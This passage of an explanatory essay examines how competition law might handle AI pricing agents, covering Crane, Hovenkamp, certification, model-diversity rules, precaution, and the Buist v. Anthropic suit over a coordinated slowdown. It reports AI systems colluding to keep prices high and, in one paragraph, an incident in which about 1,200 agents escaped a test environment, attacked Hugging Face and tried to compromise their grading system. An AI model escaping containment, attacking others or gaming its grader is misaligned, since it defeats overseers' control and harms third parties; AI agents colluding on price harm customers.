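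An effective order would have to separate the decision-makers as well as the shares. The Competition Commission already required BAA to sell to buyers that it had approved. An authority could add conditions about the model:

- The buyer must be able to change the model's instructions and replace the model without the seller's or the supplier's consent.
- The company's copy must not communicate with the seller's copies or use their confidential data.
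- For some years, the company must take its main decisions with a different model or with human managers.

The last condition is the hardest to write. Two products with different names may be versions of one underlying model, and Lee found that mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The authority could instead test how a buyer's model behaves, for example by running it in a simulated market with the seller's model and checking whether it undercuts when that would be profitable. The test would need repeating after the sale, because the supplier can update the model. The law professor Daniel Crane would go further and regulate the aims an AI system pursues.

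## Whether antitrust can survive advanced AI: Crane, Hovenkamp and proposed reforms

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, arrived at that proposal by asking whether competition law has a long-term future. The phrase "coming wave" comes from a book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar about AI, synthetic biology and related technologies. Crane thinks these technologies could end antitrust as we know it within years or decades, though he calls the forecast speculative and recommends no immediate changes.

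### Four assumptions behind antitrust

According to Crane, antitrust depends on four assumptions:

1. Information: competitive markets are the best way to find out what people want and which producers are most efficient.
2. Incentives: competition pushes firms to serve the public, whatever their managers privately want.
3. Structure: an economy can work with many independent firms, because giant ones are not inevitable.
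4. Conduct: the law can detect and stop anticompetitive behaviour.

Information and incentives are reasons to want competition, while structure and conduct concern whether the law can bring it about.

The assumption about information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could know enough to run an economy, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. Prices bring those facts together. Crane expects AI systems to forecast demand better than prices can, and eventually to shape what people want. If a seller can create demand for its own products, customers' willingness to pay is weak evidence that the products are good for them.

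His claim about forecasting is less convincing than his claim about shaping demand. Much of the information an AI system could have about demand comes from what people buy at different prices. The agents in the pricing experiments learned about their customers this way. A system that replaced markets would lose some of the data that made its forecasts good.

Crane argues that AI reverses the usual situation with incentives. People's motives are hard to know but their actions are fairly easy to follow, so the law leaves motives alone and relies on rivalry. With an AI system, he says, programmers must state the objective explicitly, but nobody can follow the steps the system takes to pursue it.

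He expects a few "megafirms" to dominate, because software can expand almost without limit. The forty-company example suggests a different outcome, in which decisions become concentrated but ownership and market shares do not. This could happen because models are easy to copy, so one model can run many small firms.

Crane predicts that firms will use AI to collude and to exclude rivals in ways that existing prohibitions cannot reach, and that enforcers' technology will not keep up.

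Crane regards all four assumptions as necessary, so in his view the failure of any one would threaten the whole system. That seems too strong. American states regulated local electricity monopolies for decades while antitrust continued to govern most other industries. If AI makes giant firms inevitable in some industries, antitrust might stop governing those industries but still govern the rest. Crane himself expects enforcers to keep protecting competition for the immediate future, and for longer in some sectors.

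### Three responses and a new kind of regulation

Besides continuing to protect competition between firms, Crane considers having a government accept the megafirm but require its parts to compete with each other. He doubts this would last, because the forces that weaken competition between firms would also weaken it within them. The pricing experiments give his doubt some support. In Lee's market, four copies of Claude, each told to maximise a different firm's profit, kept prices high, and such copies are much like rival divisions of one company.

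That leaves regulation. Governments have long treated some industries as natural monopolies, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several, and have set prices based on the firm's costs and revenues. Crane thinks that method would work poorly for AI-run firms. He expects regulators to set the AI system's objective instead, for example by directing it to maximise social welfare and divide the gains among the firm's stakeholders.

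Lee's simulated market shows why the division matters. Economists usually measure welfare by adding firms' profits to consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they did pay. With Lee's demand formula, the figures per potential customer are:

| Price charged by all four firms | Consumer surplus | Total profit | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 (cost) | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
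| 1.33 (competitive) | 1.02 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces total welfare by only 13%, but customers lose almost two-thirds of their surplus. An AI system told to maximise total welfare would have little basis for choosing between the two lower prices. The regulator would have to decide how much customers, workers and shareholders should each receive, which is a political question. In a real market, the regulator would also have to estimate demand, which Lee could specify.

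### Whether anyone can read an AI system's objective

Crane's proposal works only if regulators can tell what an AI system is trying to do. His description fits the Q-learning programs in the older pricing experiments, because a programmer writes down the reward each program is built to maximize. It fits language models poorly. Anyone with access can read the training score their developers chose and the instructions their users wrote, but the models' behaviour also depends on tendencies acquired in training, which nobody wrote down.

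Lee gave every agent the same instruction, yet copies of Claude, DeepSeek and GPT priced very differently, so a regulator could not have predicted their pricing by reading the instruction.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides more dramatic evidence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from the company's closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and they tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The test gave them a score to pursue but no instructions to do any of this.

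Crane could answer that a regulator does not need to understand a model completely, because the regulator could write the instruction itself and then check the results. That is reasonable, but the regulator would then be regulating behaviour as much as objectives.

The weakness in his premise also undercuts his case against antitrust. He says the law relies on competition because it cannot regulate human motives directly. If the aims of AI systems are hard to read too, that reason for relying on competition still holds.

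### Hovenkamp's case for the existing law

Herbert Hovenkamp, who co-wrote the treatise that the Ninth Circuit quoted in the Las Vegas hotel case, thinks existing law can deal with much algorithmic price-fixing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between at least two independent actors, but it "does not specify who must do the agreeing". A seller's agreement with the supplier of its pricing software can therefore be enough, even though the software is a tool and sells nothing in the seller's market. Courts have long applied the Act to agreements between firms that do not compete, and in the 1920s they applied it to subscription reports on market prices.

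Hovenkamp calls such software "the perfect cartel manager" because it can easily work out what a cartel should charge. In the simplest textbook case, the most profitable price is

p = c / (1 − 1/e),

where c is the cost of one more unit and e is the elasticity of demand for the whole cartel's product. If a hotel room costs $60 a night to provide and e is 2, the cartel price is $120. He adds that the calculation need not be accurate. If the software wrongly took e to be 2.5, it would charge $100, and the cartel would still earn 96% of the maximum profit.

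He distinguishes the arrangements by what sellers have committed themselves to:

- If the software collects sellers' data and returns it in aggregated form, the arrangement is an exchange of information. The Supreme Court condemned one such exchange in 1921 and allowed another in 1925.
- If the supplier only sends information out and never checks what subscribers charge, it is still an exchange of information, though a plaintiff can use it as evidence of price-fixing.
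- If each subscriber agrees with the supplier to charge the recommended price, it is a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the subscribers have never agreed on a price with one another.
- If the supplier controls the prices itself, Hovenkamp counts that as an easy case too.

He thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong about the Las Vegas hotels. But his argument about separate commitments goes further than most courts have, because most also require a "rim", an agreement connecting the competitors to each other. The Tennessee judge he quotes on RealPage noted that the landlords reasonably believed their competitors were using the same data and methods. That belief is evidence of a rim, but owners who know nothing of each other don't hold it.

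Hovenkamp also writes that algorithmic collusion still needs human participation, and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. A reader commenting on his post asked whether the law could reach agents that learn from one another to avoid competing on price. That situation resembles the third version of the forty-company example, where no human has agreed to anything.

| Version of the example | Crane's regulation of objectives | Hovenkamp's reading of Section 1 |
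| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner for all forty | Could cover all forty, including the twenty in separate markets | Does not apply between them, because a firm cannot conspire with itself |
| Forty owners, copies that do not communicate | Could cover all forty, through the owners' instructions or the shared model | Covers the twenty in one market if the owners commit to the model's prices or the supplier controls them |
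| No human in charge, copies with a shared aim | Depends on finding an aim that nobody wrote down | Does not apply without human participation |

Hovenkamp's approach needs no new statute, but it leaves out most of the forty companies. Crane's approach could cover all forty, but it requires a regulator with far more power over private firms than any competition authority has now.

### Certifying agents before they make decisions

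*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes something between the two. Before letting a reasoning model make market decisions, a firm would have to test the model in representative situations and show that it did not undermine competition. The law would presume that such models collude unless the firm proved otherwise.

Human managers may lawfully watch their rivals and keep prices high, so forbidding a model to do the same seems unfair. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and courts can hardly police it, and that neither reason applies to AI agents. This is partly right, because courts can order changes to software, but tacit collusion is not always easy for models. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell almost to the competitive level with five firms, which makes a general presumption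 of collusion hard to justify.

Certifiers would compare a model's prices in simulated markets with the competitive price. They would have to check prices as well as profits, because Lee's profit-based index made the overpriced GPT markets look competitive. They would also have to choose which models it competes against. Four firms choosing among four models can form 35 different markets, of which Lee tested 11. Twenty firms choosing among ten models can form about 10 million, so certifiers could test only a sample, and every update to a model would make some results out of date.

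A competition authority or licensed laboratories could issue the certificates, and the firms using the models would presumably pay for the tests. Large firms could afford this more easily than the small ones that might compete with them. A model might also behave differently outside the test, and some models may try to influence the result, as happened when agents attacked their grading system.

Certification would cover separate owners and companies that nobody directs, since it requires neither an agreement nor evidence of intent. It would do little about the twenty companies in separate markets, because a model that competes hard in each market would rightly be certified.

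### Requiring a diversity of models

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policies promoting algorithmic diversity could discourage collusion. They think language models and Q-learning programs failed to sustain high prices together because neither could interpret the other's price signals. They also propose that merger reviews consider whether a deal would make competitors' pricing objectives more alike, for instance by leading them to give future profits the same weight.

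An authority could measure diversity by calculating the HHI for models instead of firms. If twenty equal companies all use one model, the index is 10,000. If they divide equally among four models, it is 4 × 25² = 2,500. They would need at least six models in roughly equal use to get below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The calculation is simple, but it may measure the wrong thing. In the pricing experiments, mixing language models did not reliably lower prices, but pairing different kinds of algorithm did, as did giving firms unequal data or patience. An authority could hardly order half the firms in a market to be less patient or use worse data. Q-learning programs also start by setting prices mostly at random, so a firm required to use one might lose a lot of money while the program learned.

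To enforce such a rule, the authority would need to know which model each company uses, what instructions the company gives it and what data it receives. Companies do not normally publish any of this. If one model is much better than the rest, the rule would also make some companies worse at their work, and some of the harm would fall on their customers. The rule is most defensible as a condition in a merger or break-up, where the authority is already examining the companies.

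### Banning algorithms that punish price cuts

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a narrower rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He reasoned that courts look for agreements because they cannot see the strategies in managers' minds that keep a cartel together. But they can examine a pricing algorithm, so the law could ban algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding rivals that cooperate and punishing those that do not. An enforcer would look for such a strategy in the code or test how the algorithm responds to a rival's price cut.

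Reading a language model's code is little use, so enforcing the ban would require tests like Tran and Yu's forced price cut. An agency or a court-appointed expert could run such a test on a preserved copy of the model.

Punishment is hard to identify because competitors also cut their prices when a rival does. Suppose that in Lee's market three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50. If one of the other three cared only about its immediate profit, it would respond by charging 1.46. Under Tran and Yu's definition, only a price below 1.46 would count as punishment, so a firm that charged 1.40 would be breaking the law, while one that charged 1.46 would be competing. A court could not tell the two apart without a good estimate of demand. If companies feared such cases, some might stop matching price cuts, which would hurt their customers.

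The ban might also miss most of the problem. Most of the instructed language models that Tran and Yu tested did not punish price cuts, so the ban would not cover them even if they kept prices high. A broader ban on any algorithm that charges more than the competitive price would cover them, but it would amount to price regulation.

### Precautionary intervention

Certification, diversity rules and Harrington's ban aim at high prices in a particular market. In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos instead considers how authorities should act when they do not yet know what harm a technology will do. He recommends the precautionary principle, which allows an authority to intervene on credible evidence of a serious threat before the harm occurs. Under the weak form of the principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction, while the strong form requires the authority to act once the threat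 passes a set threshold.

Authorities usually compare expected costs. Suppose that a group of companies run by one model might become impossible to dislodge, at a cost to society of $10 billion. Restrictions that would certainly prevent this would cost $400 million if they turned out to be unnecessary. Intervention is worthwhile if

chance of harm × $10 billion > (1 − chance of harm) × $400 million,

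which is true when the chance is above about 3.8%. An authority that put it at 5% would act and one that put it at 3% would wait, yet nobody today could estimate it that precisely. Lianos argues that the usual method breaks down in such cases, especially when a change would be hard to reverse or when small effects build up until a whole system shifts.

Authorities can take precautions without banning everything that might be dangerous. Lianos describes measures that are proportionate to the threat and that authorities introduce in steps, so they can learn more before going further. They could also use presumptions, which make a company explain itself when certain warning signs appear. Competition law already allows some precaution, since Section 7 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be" to lessen competition.

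Of the four reforms, only this one could reach the twenty companies in separate markets, because it could treat their combined growth as the threat. An authority might begin by requiring companies to report which model makes their decisions, which would cost little. It could then limit how many companies one model may run. American courts would not accept such limits without a new statute, since consumers in any of those markets might be paying less than before.

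Precaution raises the risk of stopping something useful. If the model runs companies better than people do, precaution keeps prices higher, and perhaps wages lower, while it lasts. It also gives officials wide discretion, which established firms could exploit by describing every new competitor as a threat.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Competition law can also hinder precautions that competitors agree on among themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models until safety research caught up. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The docket number is 3:26-cv-10693 (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

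The complaint alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies coordinated largely on the day of the essay, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

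According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it. They date the coordination to July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Both sides can use that statement, because such pressure would make a laboratory worried about safety want its rivals to slow down too, and it is also why cartel members want an agreement.

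The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the others. That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an unlawful agreement.

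The plaintiffs have public statements to cite, while customers of the twenty companies would probably never find similar ones. But praising a rival's essay does not amount to promising to follow it, and Amodei's proposal began with independent evaluators inside each company, which need not slow development. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to prove their loss, because nobody knows how good a subscription would have been if development had continued at full speed.

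### Whether safety cooperation needs an exemption

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Altman disagreed, saying the companies didn't have to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

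American officials were skeptical of calls for an AI antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). The EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition itself reduces the risks of AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

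AI companies persisted, and in October Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Those who favour an exemption or a safe harbour can cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because an agreement to develop AI more slowly on safety grounds looks similar to the one in that case. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for safety as well as price. Crane quotes the same decision to illustrate the belief in competition that underlies antitrust law.

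Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, and that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. Under that act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and ventures that notify the government avoid treble damages. But the act generally does not protect limits on what members research outside the venture, and a pacing agreement would consist mainly of such limits.

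Opponents of an exemption say that the law already allows genuine safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said it allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, believes that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows a restriction that a lawful joint project reasonably needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the laboratories had harmed their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised shared safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect.

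Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to large rivals writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion has a European precedent, which Clubic also mentions. Carmakers that worked together on reducing emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

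Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One, citing the engineers' case, objected that an agency should not weigh lost competition against safety at all.

Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do together. They can probably share technical warnings without one, because the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Common testing standards are riskier but defensible if each company still decides what to release. Companies would need an exemption mainly for agreements on how fast models may improve or when they may be released. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not settle whether such agreements are legal.

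Congress was considering a much narrower proposal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* described the plan, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. It would not cover a slowdown, but it might help with the third version of the forty-company example, since a developer that noticed copies of its model pursuing a shared aim could warn other developers without fear of a lawsuit.

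The leading developers could face a similar problem if they tried to prevent high prices by all agreeing to train their models to undercut rivals whenever doing so is profitable. Shoppers would benefit, but the businesses that license the models might prefer one that avoids price wars, and they could complain that the developers had agreed not to offer it. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a merger case, the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market excuse harm to competition in another. A statute requiring the same training would avoid this difficulty, because the developers would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another.
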